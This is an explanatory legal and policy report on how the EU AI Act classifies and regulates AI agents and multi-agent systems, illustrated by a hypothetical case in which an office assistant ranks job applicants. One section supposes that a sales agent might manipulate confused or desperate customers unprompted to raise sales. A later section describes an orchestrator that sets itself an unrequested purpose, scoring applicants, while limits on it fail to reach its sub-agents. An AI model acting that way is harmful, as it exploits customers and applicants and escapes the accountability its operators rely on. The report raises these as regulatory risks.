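# How Frontier AI Regulation Applies to AI Agents and Multi-Agent Systems

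## What AI agents are and what existing laws regulate

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through several steps, using software tools and changing things outside itself, with limited human involvement. If someone asks how to move a meeting, a chatbot gives advice, while an agent with access to the calendar finds a free hour, moves the meeting and writes to everyone invited. Companies already use agents to answer customers, screen job applicants, support clinical decisions and manage critical infrastructure, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the European rules that bind firms building agents.

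The EU AI Act has no legal category for agents. Nannini and colleagues think the legislature left it out deliberately, choosing to regulate AI systems whatever their internal design so that it would not have to rewrite the definition each time the technology changed. Agents therefore fall under rules written around models, products, uses and companies. How well those rules fit an agent depends on how it works.

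### The parts of an agent

An AI agent combines a model with a scaffold. The model is a trained network of numerical weights that takes in text and produces text (many models also handle images and sound). By itself, it cannot take actions such as opening a file or sending a message. The scaffold is the software that developers wrap around the model to let it act. It contains instructions that set the agent's role and limits, a memory for notes from earlier work, and tools, which are connections to other software such as a mailbox, database, web browser or payment service.

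The Singapore government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has issued guidance for companies on such systems, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). A legal summary, Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*, lists nearly the same parts: model, instructions, memory, tools, and planning and reasoning. In practice, the planning is mostly text that the model produces while the scaffold runs the model in a loop.

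An AI office assistant might receive the request "move Tuesday's budget meeting to a day when all five of us can come". The scaffold sends the model this request along with the standing instructions, any relevant notes from memory and a list of the available tools. The model outputs a plan and a first tool call, which is a line of structured text specifying the five calendars to fetch. The scaffold fetches the calendars, adds them to the text and sends everything back to the model. The model's next output identifies Thursday at ten as free and includes a tool call to move the meeting. The scaffold moves it and returns a confirmation, and the model then checks the result against the request. If the room is taken, the loop repeats. It ends when the model marks the task as finished or the scaffold pauses for a person's input.

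The weights normally stay the same throughout, but the model's input text, the contents of the memory and the state of the outside world (here, a calendar) change. An agent can therefore behave differently in June than it did in March, even though nobody has retrained the model.

Nannini and colleagues describe the same process in terms of five features: an agent breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls external tools, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each, alters things outside the system, and adjusts its plan to the results. They treat tool use as the critical difference between an agent and a standalone language model. The amount of human approval ranges from confirmation of every action to none.

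Different companies may control different layers of an agent. Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief for the Mila research institute in Quebec, gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It combines a model, an application layer for developers and settings that the user controls. A fault in the agent's behavior may originate in any of these layers.

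### Copies, sub-agents and other firms' agents

Each time someone starts an agent, the scaffold opens a running copy, called an agent instance, with its own task, context and permissions. A thousand employees can run a thousand instances of one product at once, all on identical weights, and one instance may have access to payroll data while another does not.

An instance can also start other instances. For example, an agent given two hundred documents may split them into batches, start a new instance with instructions for each batch, and collect the answers. The instance that assigns the work is the orchestrator, and those that receive it are sub-agents. Sub-agents can run on a different model from the orchestrator, and Nugteren notes that many current products pass document processing to smaller models. The user generally sees a single interface and may not know that the agent delegated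 any work.

Agents from different firms can also work together, but they need a common language. Google published one, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), in April 2025. *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025) explains that a firm describes its agent's abilities in a machine-readable "Agent Card". Another firm's agent, the client, uses the card to find a suitable agent and sends it a task. This remote agent works on the task for seconds or days, reports its progress and returns a result. The two agents need not share memory, tools or context, so the client's firm receives messages and a result but may never learn how the remote agent did the work or whether it used sub-agents.

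The announcement uses recruitment as its example. A hiring manager's agent asks specialised agents for candidates and schedules interviews, and another agent then helps with background checks. This is a vendor's account of a design at launch. More than fifty companies had endorsed the protocol, but the announcement includes no data on its use. *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (Axios, August 2026) reported that A2A was moving to the Agentic AI Foundation, where it would join the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting agents to tools and data.

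A multi-agent system consists of several agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not one party runs them all. Examples include an orchestrator with its sub-agents, and unrelated parties' agents trading in the same market. These systems differ greatly in how much control any one party has. Nugteren distinguishes orchestration under one provider from interactions across company boundaries, where no single actor has full visibility.

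A model is a set of weights that can be used in thousands of products. A system is one such product, made up of the model and its scaffold. An instance is a single run of a system. It is harder to say whether a run that someone later restarts from the same memory is still the same agent. A multi-agent system may have no owner.

### What AI laws regulate

AI laws usually regulate models, systems or products, uses, or companies. The EU AI Act regulates all four, which makes it a convenient example.

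The EU AI Act's rules on models cover general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. GPAI models with systemic risk face heavier duties. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the European Commission can also designate models as posing such risk. The company that supplies the model must meet these duties, whatever agents others build on it.

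The Act, however, mainly regulates AI systems. Nannini and colleagues conclude that an agent meets every element of the statutory definition of an AI system. They add that when one firm builds an agent on another firm's model, as with most agents on sale, the Act regulates the model and the system separately, with different duties and often different companies responsible. The Act also covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as software that serves as a safety component in robot-assisted surgery.

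The rules that apply then depend largely on how people use the system. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, and high-risk uses such as scoring exams, assessing credit and sorting CVs. In the classification by Nannini and colleagues, a customer-service agent that looks up orders and issues refunds mainly faces a duty of transparency, but the same agent becomes high-risk, with no change to its architecture, if a company integrates it into credit or insurance decisions. They argue that an agent's legal position depends on the field in which it works, the actions it takes and the people whose rights those actions affect.

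Other rules depend on a company's size or ownership. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus" that amended the Act in July 2026, gives small and mid-sized firms lighter treatment on several points. Where the same corporate group supplies both the GPAI model and the system built on it, the Commission's AI Office generally has exclusive power to supervise that system. If an independent firm built an identical agent on the same model, national authorities would normally supervise it.

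Most duties under the Act fall on providers and deployers. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as a person or organisation that develops an AI system or GPAI model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name or trademark, for payment or free of charge. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. One company can be both. Because only people and organisations can hold these roles, they still belong to a person or organisation when an orchestrator starts a sub-agent.

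None of the four objects is the running instance.

### Where agents strain these categories

The first difficulty is that agents take actions themselves, such as sending an email or making a payment, whereas a chatbot's text usually does harm only after a person has read it and acted on it. How dangerous an agent is depends heavily on its permissions, which somebody often grants long after the model maker has finished testing. Nugteren writes that an agent that can only query a search engine differs in kind from one with access to financial systems or communications.

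Agents also accumulate memory and work on tasks for days, and a customer can give them a new purpose with one sentence. The Act addresses changes after release through the concept of a "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. In Nugteren's view, this concept assumes separate events, such as a new version, whereas an agent may adapt slightly with every task. A regulator might therefore be unable to identify when a substantial modification occurred.

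Coordination is another problem. When an agent delegates, several instances and perhaps several firms contribute to one outcome, but each firm holds only its own logs. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to analyse how their systems interact with others, but Nugteren points out that it contains no mechanism for them to pool their findings.

Scholars disagree about how serious these problems are. Nannini and colleagues summarise earlier legal scholarship as arguing that the Act assumes discrete technical artifacts, static risk profiles and fixed roles, and that agents don't fit these assumptions. They are less pessimistic, and think the framework addresses the main risks in principle. The Act's definition of an AI system already mentions "varying levels of autonomy" and adaptiveness after deployment. In early 2026 they found that official guidance on agents was missing, and the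 Commission began to supply it in draft that May. Such guidance can only settle how existing duties apply to agents, so a company that the Act leaves out would still have no duties under it.

### The case of A, B and C

This report uses a hypothetical case to test each part of the law. Company A trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it. Company B builds an office assistant for calendars, correspondence and documents on A's model and sells it under B's own name. Company C, an employer in the EU, buys the assistant. The three companies have no common owner.

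For some months C's staff use the assistant to manage their diaries, and it stores notes in its memory on how they like to work. Then C's personnel manager asks it to rank the applicants for a job. The assistant starts three sub-agents. One extracts the facts from the CVs, one compares them with the job advertisement, and one drafts a ranked list. The assistant also contacts a background-check firm's agent, which returns a short report on each applicant. The manager invites the top-ranked applicants to interview and rejects the rest.

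One of the rejected applicants complains.

### The EU AI Act's timetable

The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties start in stages, so what the applicant can rely on depends partly on the date. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the dates as they stand after the Digital Omnibus. The table also includes the deadline for older GPAI models, from WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

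| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of GPAI model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement powers over GPAI providers |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | General deadline for GPAI models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
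| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

For a year, providers of new GPAI models had duties that nobody could enforce. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information and access to a model, require measures against risk, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with providers as the preferred first step, with formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

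The high-risk duties for listed uses were due to begin on the same day in August 2026. The European Union's amending regulation delayed them by sixteen months because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also clarified a grace period for providers that have lawfully put at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the duties begin. They may keep supplying units of the same type and model without meeting the duties, as long as the design stays unchanged. This test suits products that are finished when sold, but it leaves open whether an agent's memory, accumulated over months, could amount to a change of design.

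The EU AI Act's high-risk duties begin in December 2027, so they will not yet apply to an employer who uses an AI system to rank applicants in October 2026. EU data protection law, which has a separate rule on automated decisions, already applies.

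## How the EU AI Act classifies an agent

Whether the high-risk duties will apply to B's office assistant in December 2027 depends on how the Act classifies it. A lawyer would first determine whether the assistant is a model or a system, which is fairly clear, and then which risk class it belongs to. The risk class is harder to determine because it depends on the use B intended, and the assistant will attempt almost any office task that someone types in.

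### Model, system or both

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input, for explicit or implicit objectives, how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments.

B's assistant clearly meets two of these elements because it runs on computers and pursues the goals that C's staff give it. Nannini and colleagues interpret the autonomy element as covering agents with any amount of human approval, and count the growth of an agent's memory as adaptation. An agent without memory would still qualify, since the definition doesn't require adaptation.

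Inference separates agents from ordinary automation. A script that declines every meeting after six o'clock applies a rule that a programmer wrote. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026) place traditional out-of-office emails and rule-based quick replies outside the definition. B's assistant, by contrast, has to work out which call to make next from the request and five calendars.

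The word "outputs" in the definition is awkward to apply to agents, because the examples given are predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, but not actions. When the assistant moves a meeting, the model outputs only the tool call, and the scaffold changes the calendar. Nannini and colleagues place that change under the last element of the definition, influence on an environment. The Commission goes further in its July guidelines and counts "any type of content or actions" as output.

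For B's assistant the choice makes no difference, because the tool call is an output on either reading. It could matter for a provider outside the EU, which the Act covers if someone uses the system's output in the Union. An agent that runs abroad might cancel a hotel booking in Lisbon without sending any text to anyone there. The Act plainly applies if the cancellation is an output, but the provider could argue that it doesn't if the cancellation is only the effect of one. The Commission's wording supports applying the Act, but the Commission wrote it to explain when a system interacts with people, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

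Article 3(63) covers the general-purpose AI (GPAI) model underneath the agent, here A's model. Article 3(66) defines a GPAI system as an AI system that is based on a GPAI model and can serve a variety of purposes, both directly and as part of other AI systems. B's assistant probably qualifies, since it handles documents and correspondence on any subject. If B had limited it to a single task, such as filing invoices, it would still be an AI system based on a GPAI model, but not a GPAI system. The single product that C's staff use therefore falls under several legal definitions.

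The European Commission reaches much the same result in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its help desk for the Act. It writes that an agent typically contains at least a GPAI model, and is an AI system because it usually has some form of interface. The Commission says only "typically" because people use the word "agent" for different things, but it concludes that the definitions of an AI system and a GPAI model "are sufficient to cover AI agents".

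In the same answer, the Commission describes its regulatory considerations as "only preliminary". Nannini and colleagues quoted that phrase in April 2026, and it remained after the Commission updated the page with the postponed dates for high-risk duties. The Commission has since been more specific about agents in guidelines on narrower subjects, first in a May draft on high-risk classification and then in the July guidelines on transparency.

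Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) agree in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents are AI systems, but they point out that most of the Act's substantive obligations apply only to high-risk systems, and many agents may not be high-risk. Their analysis extends *Ahead of the Curve*, a June 2025 report that Oueslati wrote with Robin Staes-Polet for The Future Society, a policy organisation. Nannini and colleagues cite The Future Society's further concern that the technical standards now in preparation "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

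### How an agent becomes high-risk

Article 6 sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. Article 6(1) covers products and their safety components when the EU safety laws listed in Annex I require an outside body to assess the product. According to Nannini and colleagues, a clinical agent that suggests diagnoses falls under Article 6(1) if its intended purpose meets the definition of a medical device.

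Article 6(2) covers systems that their providers intend for a use listed in Annex III. The annex lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Article 6(2) does not cover a system that works in one of these areas but serves none of the listed uses. Point 4(a) covers recruitment and selection. Nannini and colleagues read it as including an agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates or routes interview scheduling according to applicants' attributes, however its provider describes the technology.

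The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), dated 19 May, explain how the Commission reads Article 6. They are not binding but are the most detailed official account of how classification would work for agents.

Agents differ widely in how much human approval they require, but the European Commission gives approval no weight in deciding whether a system has a listed use. An agent that asks the personnel manager to confirm every step falls into the same class as one that asks nobody, because confirmation does not change what the agent is for. A single listed use is also enough, even if the provider intends the system for many other things.

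### Exemptions for minor tasks

A provider can take a system out of the high-risk class under Article 6(3) if the system only does work of a kind that does not materially influence a decision. It must fit at least one of four descriptions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of something a person has already completed
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review
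- it prepares the ground for an assessment

The provider makes this judgment itself, before the system goes on the market. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte stresses in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that a provider cannot rely on the exemption without a documented self-assessment.

The Commission wants authorities to interpret all four conditions narrowly. In one of its examples, a system scans visa files, converts them to text, sorts them into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates. It could qualify as procedural, provided it doesn't rank or hide documents or label any "useful" or "less useful". A system that gives an official the relevant legal provisions could count as preparatory, but one that recommends an outcome in the individual case could not.

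Agents don't fit these limits well. An agent that receives two hundred documents and writes a two-page summary has to decide which documents matter, which looks much like the judgment that disqualifies the visa system. To stay within the limits, the provider would need to restrict the agent to fixed steps, which removes much of the reason for using one.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Judging how well an applicant would do a job counts as profiling, but sorting people by age or height alone does not necessarily count, because it involves no assessment or prediction.

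### Why intended purpose fits open-ended agents badly

Both the list in Annex III and the exemptions refer to the system's intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as the provider specifies it in instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The provider has to classify the system before it goes on the market, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it for a listed purpose.

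Classifying a system by its intended purpose works well for a program that reads X-rays, but the user's request later determines much of an agent's purpose. The same assistant can book a room one day and rank job applicants the next, with the same weights, tools and permissions.

Nannini and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma for firms that build general agent platforms. Such a firm cannot predict how its customers will use the platform. It can exclude uses in employment, credit and healthcare, by contract and by technical means, or it can build to the standard of the most demanding class it can reasonably foresee. If it does neither, a customer's high-risk use may later subject the firm to the duties of a high-risk provider.

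According to Gardhouse and colleagues, it is unsettled whether a provider can avoid the high-risk class by describing its agent as intended for other uses, or whether authorities may disregard that description and consider how people actually use the agent.

Under the European Commission's May draft, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. This applies especially where the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote them. Any limits have to be clear, concrete and coherent across all the provider's materials.

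A provider therefore gains nothing by staying silent. The draft classifies a general-purpose agent as high-risk by default, and the provider has to act to remove it from that class. Gardhouse and colleagues welcome this as "much-needed clarity".

The draft is weaker against a provider that excludes high-risk uses clearly and consistently. If B's materials leave recruitment open, a foreseeable request to rank applicants counts towards the intended purpose. If they consistently exclude recruitment, the same request becomes "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition lies outside the intended purpose. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) advises providers to word their contracts and promotional materials carefully and to avoid promoting high-risk uses unless they mean to sell a high-risk system.

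The test concerns what the provider writes and shows to customers. The draft's general principles don't require the agent to refuse a forbidden request, although Nannini and colleagues recommend technical limits as well as contractual ones. B could forbid use in recruitment in every document and still sell an assistant that ranks applicants for anyone who asks. The Act's duty to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse is one of the requirements for high-risk systems, so a provider that excludes its system from that class also avoids the duty. The exclusion then mainly moves the legal risk to the customer.

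The Commission does not appear to have published a final version as of early October 2026. The compliance vendor Secure Privacy reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* that the Commission extended the consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July and has promised to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The paragraph on general-purpose systems, the most important one for agent builders in the draft's general principles, could still change.

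### Nine kinds of agent

Nannini and colleagues sort agents into nine categories and list the laws that each category's actions trigger. The table includes only the parts about the AI Act.

| Kind of agent | Typical actions | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Answers queries, issues refunds | Transparency duties; high-risk if it feeds credit or insurance decisions |
| Recruitment | Screens CVs, ranks candidates | High-risk |
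| Coding | Writes, tests and deploys code | Transparency duties |
| Finance and accounting | Processes invoices, triggers payments | High-risk if it assesses creditworthiness |
| Sales and marketing | Drafts outreach, runs campaigns | Transparency duties, including marking of synthetic content |
| Research | Searches and summarises documents | Transparency duties; lower risk unless it feeds high-risk decisions |
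| IT operations | Detects and repairs faults | High-risk if it manages critical infrastructure |
| Healthcare | Summarises records, suggests diagnoses | High-risk as a medical device |
| Personal assistant | Manages email, calendars and travel | Transparency duties |

Most of these agents have the same architecture, so the differences in the last column come from the fields they are used in and the actions they take. The Act supports this, since neither route in Article 6 mentions how a system works inside. The table is an analysis of typical products, not a survey of what is on sale.

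Classification also depends on what the agent does within its field. The healthcare row includes scheduling, and the table marks the whole row as high-risk "by definition". Elsewhere in the paper, high-risk status depends on whether the agent meets the definition of a medical device, which is the better statement of the law. An agent that only books hospital appointments probably doesn't meet it. Similarly, in recruitment, choosing candidates is selection, but sending invitations to people a manager has already chosen is clerical work.

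Each row of the table describes a job, but a general agent can do several of these jobs. B sells a personal assistant, which is in the last row. C's personnel manager can assign it a recruitment agent's work with a one-sentence instruction.

### Rules for agents outside the high-risk class

The bans in Article 5 apply to every AI system. The European Commission considers the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities particularly relevant to agents. A sales agent could breach these two bans without being told to, if pressuring confused or desperate customers raised its sales. The Commission says providers may need to build in safeguards against prohibited practices that are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The bans also cover emotion recognition in the workplace, which is relevant to employers who let agents conduct video meetings.

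Article 50 contains the transparency duties. Article 50(1) requires providers of systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way, with an exception for standard editing help. Both duties also apply to open-source agents.

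In its July guidelines, the European Commission applies Article 50(1) to any agent that can interact with the person instructing it or with others it meets while doing its task, for instance when it makes bookings, handles correspondence or negotiates contracts. Such an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. *Interaktivni sistemi UI, ki so v neposredni interakciji s fizičnimi osebami*, guidance from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, likewise counts agents that can interact with people as interactive AI systems.

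Naming the principal goes further than the Act's wording, which requires that people be informed that they are interacting with an AI system. The Commission justifies it by the need for transparency about who has delegated authority to the agent and who is accountable for its actions. That aim is sensible, because a hotel that receives a booking from an agent needs to know whose booking it is more than it needs to know that software made it. But a provider that refused to comply could argue that the Commission has added a duty the legislature did not enact.

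A provider often cannot know in advance whether its agent will interact with a person, since an email to a supplier may reach a clerk or another agent. In such cases, the Commission wants providers to build the disclosure into the agent's architecture and instructions, so that the agent identifies itself whenever it is reasonably likely to encounter a person. The agent should also identify itself to its own user at every new interaction and at key steps, such as authorisation and reporting, including when it relies on the outputs of other AI systems.

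Article 50(1) does not cover background calls between agents whose outputs are not meant to reach a person. It may still cover an agent in a multi-agent system where only other agents communicate with people. The guidelines leave some doubt about whether it covers an agent whose work reaches people only after another agent has rewritten it.

The European Commission approved the content of these guidelines on 20 July in its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), and said that they would apply only after formal adoption, once all the translations were ready. The web page for the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) now carries most of the translations and describes the guidelines as adopted, but gives no date of formal adoption. The duties in Article 50 apply in any case, because they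 come from the Act.

### When C asks for a ranking

B sells its product as an assistant for calendars, correspondence and documents. A CV is a document, so that description does not exclude recruitment. If the rest of B's materials are as general, then under the Commission's draft the assistant would count as having a high-risk purpose from the day B put it on the market. The personnel manager's request would not affect this classification, which would apply even if no customer ever used the assistant to hire anyone.

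If B's terms of service forbade recruitment but its website showed a personnel team using the assistant to shortlist candidates, the prohibition would fail because the example promotes that use. If B had excluded recruitment clearly in all its materials, the assistant would not be high-risk when C bought it. C would be using it outside its intended purpose, and Article 25 would determine whether C had become the provider by changing that purpose.

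Article 6(3) would not exempt the assistant from high-risk classification. The European Commission says that a system that scores or ranks data relevant to a decision does more than a narrow procedural task, and a ranked list of named applicants is too specific to be preparatory. The assistant also evaluates how well each person would do the job, which is profiling, and Article 6(3) does not exempt systems that profile people.

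The high-risk duties take effect too late to help the rejected applicant. Article 50 already applies, but the manager read the list and wrote to the applicants herself. The European Commission treats that as mediated contact, which Article 50(1) does not cover, so the applicant has no right under that provision to learn that an AI system produced the ranking. If the assistant had written to the applicants itself, it would have had to identify itself as AI and, on the Commission's reading, name C as its principal.

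Once the high-risk duties begin, and if the assistant is high-risk, Article 26(11) will require C, as deployer, to tell people that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them.

### One system or several

An orchestrator, three sub-agents and a background-check firm's agent all contributed to the ranking. The Act has no rule on whether they form one AI system or several, which can affect their classification. The first sub-agent turns CVs into structured facts, and recital 53 gives converting unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. If each sub-agent were a separate system, a provider could divide a high-risk job into pieces and claim an exemption for some of them.

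The European Commission tries to prevent this in the May draft. It would treat several AI systems as a single system for high-risk classification if they form part of a more complex system and their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. It explicitly includes agentic systems that coordinate through linked actions, as long as those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. WSGR Data Advisor gives the example of agents that supply data to a decision-making system.

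This works adequately for B's three sub-agents. B designed the assistant to delegate, the sub-agents are not separate systems to the customer, and their outputs feed directly into the list. The sub-agent that extracts facts therefore loses its exemption.

The draft is less consistent about where a combined system ends. One paragraph lets procedural functions keep their exemption if they are genuinely separable and do not feed outputs that materially influence a case. Another denies the exemption to any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without that qualification. This second paragraph cites a passage about natural persons, apparently in place of the one on combined systems. Read literally, the second paragraph would make a calendar tool with a listed use high-risk merely because an agent had called it, which the Commission can hardly intend.

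Agents from other firms are harder to classify. The background-check firm's agent may well be high-risk by itself, because the firm sells checks on job applicants. Suppose the assistant also sends some foreign CVs to a translation company's agent, which it found through a public Agent Card. The company sells translation of any text and has never heard of C, but its agent's output still feeds the ranking. The draft refers to components that are "configured as intended to be used" for a listed purpose, but no person configured this combination. The assistant assembled it while working, perhaps for only a few seconds, and the parts have no single provider whose intention could count.

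Where the Commission would combine several agents, it would do so only to decide the risk class. Neither the Act nor the draft has a rule for combining them for other purposes. An authority could therefore count B's assistant and the translation agent as one system when it classifies the ranking, and as two when it decides which company must keep the records.

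## Dividing responsibility among model makers, agent builders and users

The EU AI Act assigns record-keeping and other duties according to each company's role in the supply chain. In the hypothetical case, A is the provider of the GPAI model, B is the provider of the AI system, and C is the system's deployer. B and C have the duties in the table only if the assistant is high-risk, and only from December 2027.

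| Company | Main duties | What it can see and control |
|---|---|---|
| A, model provider | Document the model, inform firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data | Training data and weights |
| B, system provider | Manage risks, test and document the system, build in logging and human oversight, assess conformity before sale | Scaffold, standing instructions, choice of model and tools |
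| C, deployer | Follow B's instructions, assign competent overseers, monitor the system, keep its logs, inform the people affected | Permissions, the data it supplies, the task, and who is affected |

Gardhouse and colleagues write that model makers usually have the most expertise and money, while builders and deployers know the setting where the agent will be used. A model maker cannot foresee a risk that appears only when someone connects its model to a payroll system, so the builder and deployer have to finish the risk assessment. Other risks are easier for the model maker to reduce. For example, training a model not to repeat sensitive data is more reliable than asking every agent builder to add a filter.

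A firm does not become a model provider by building an agent around another company's model. Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, explain that under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, prompts, orchestration and tool connections do not count as significant changes to a model. The firm takes over the model maker's duties only if it alters the weights, using roughly a third of the original training compute.

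### When a downstream firm becomes the provider

Roles can change after a sale. Under Article 25(1), a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on a provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market
- it substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk
- it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk

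A change of purpose matters most for agents because it requires no engineering. The Act does not state how much new use is enough to change the purpose. If C adopted a policy of ranking all applicants with the assistant, it would clearly change the purpose, but a single request from one manager is a harder case. Hacker and Holweg think high-risk use by a deployer is generally enough.

Hacker and Holweg also identify a problem with medical agents. Software normally counts as a medical device only if its manufacturer intended a medical use, and the Court of Justice confirmed this under the previous device rules. If the AI Act followed the same logic, a doctor who used a general-purpose agent for diagnosis would never make it high-risk through the route for regulated products. They argue that Article 25 should override the manufacturer's intention, because the article would otherwise have almost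 no effect in healthcare or machinery. Under their reading, the doctor would be the provider of a high-risk AI system that is not legally a medical device. They recommend guidelines or, preferably, an amendment to settle the point.

Article 25(2) governs what happens to the original provider. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the wording in force since July. The original provider stops being the provider of "that specific AI system", which presumably means that B would still be the provider of the assistants it sells to other customers. It must cooperate closely with the new provider and, where relevant, supply:

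- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

These duties do not apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. Read literally, this exclusion cancels the whole paragraph, including the sentence that ends the original provider's role, so B would remain the provider but have no duty to cooperate. But the rest of the sentence containing the exclusion mentions only cooperation and documents, so the legislature probably meant to remove only those duties.

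The Act also does not specify how prominent the exclusion must be. In June 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, noted that the AI Office was still developing guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain.

### Who answers for the ranking

Suppose C's manager asks for the ranking in 2028, when the high-risk duties apply.

If B's materials do not exclude any uses, B is the provider of a high-risk system under the European Commission's May draft, and C remains a deployer. C has to oversee the assistant, but B should already have tested and documented it for recruitment. Article 25 does not make C a provider, because C has used the assistant for a purpose that the law already attributes to B.

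Hacker and Holweg interpret B's silence differently. They think a general purpose is not a high-risk purpose, so C would become the provider when it ranked applicants, and B would have to help C comply. They note that Article 25(1)(c) mentions general-purpose systems not classified as high-risk, and argue that this provision would be redundant if all general-purpose systems were automatically high-risk. They wrote in April, before the Commission's draft. Under the draft, the provision would not be redundant, because it could still apply to systems whose providers have excluded high-risk uses.

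If B has excluded recruitment in all its materials, C is the provider under both readings. C must then run a quality management system, write technical documentation and assess the conformity of software it did not build. If B has also said that its software must not be changed into a high-risk system, B does not have to help C.

The argument for this result is that a vendor should not have to support a customer who uses its product in a way it has clearly forbidden, and that the burden may persuade C to buy a product designed for recruitment instead. But if C goes ahead, the company with the least technical knowledge has the heaviest duties.

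On the Commission's reading, the handover duty would rarely help anyone who repurposes a general agent. Article 25(1)(c) applies to such an agent only when its provider has excluded the high-risk use, and a well-drafted exclusion also removes the handover duty. The new list of documents would mainly help firms that rebrand or modify a system that was already high-risk, or that repurpose a narrow product, such as an invoice-filing agent, whose maker never mentioned high-risk use.

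This arrangement does not include A. As a new provider, C would need to show that the data used to train the model was suitable, which only A can know. Hacker and Holweg propose restoring model makers to Article 25(2), from which they say the legislature removed them during negotiations. The July amendment did not restore them. Article 25(4) does require the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its AI model to agree in writing on information and technical access, but A has no contract with C and may not know that C exists.

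### Purposes that an orchestrator sets

Article 25 assumes that a person or company changes a system's purpose, but an orchestrator can also change it during a task. Suppose C's manager writes only "help me fill the vacancy by Friday". The orchestrator produces a plan to score the applicants and starts a sub-agent to do the scoring, so no person at B or C chose the sub-agent's purpose.

If B's materials don't exclude recruitment, B is the provider anyway, so this makes little difference. If they do exclude it, an authority would have to show that C changed the purpose. C could reply that it asked for help with a vacancy, which might have meant drafting an advertisement. That reply is weak if the manager received and used the scores, but stronger if the scoring stayed inside the agent and she saw only three interviews in her calendar.

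Delegation can also continue through several levels, since a sub-agent may start sub-agents of its own. Each agent passes on part of the task in newly generated text. If B instructs the orchestrator not to evaluate people, that limit reaches the lower levels only if every instruction repeats it or the scaffold enforces it. Hacker and Holweg similarly warn that training and test data that suited the original purpose may no longer be representative once an agent pursues a purpose its developer did not anticipate.

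If the system is high-risk, B's general duty to manage risks would cover these failures. The Act has no specific rule on passing limits down a chain of delegation, and the general duty does not apply to systems outside the high-risk class.

### Tools, hobbyists and other firms' agents

The suppliers of an agent's tools are often neither model providers nor system providers. Gardhouse and colleagues think this may be the hardest part of the problem. Suppose the connector that B's assistant uses to read CVs drops the second page of each file. The assistant would rank applicants with long careers lower because their early jobs were missing, even though the model and the scaffold had worked as designed.

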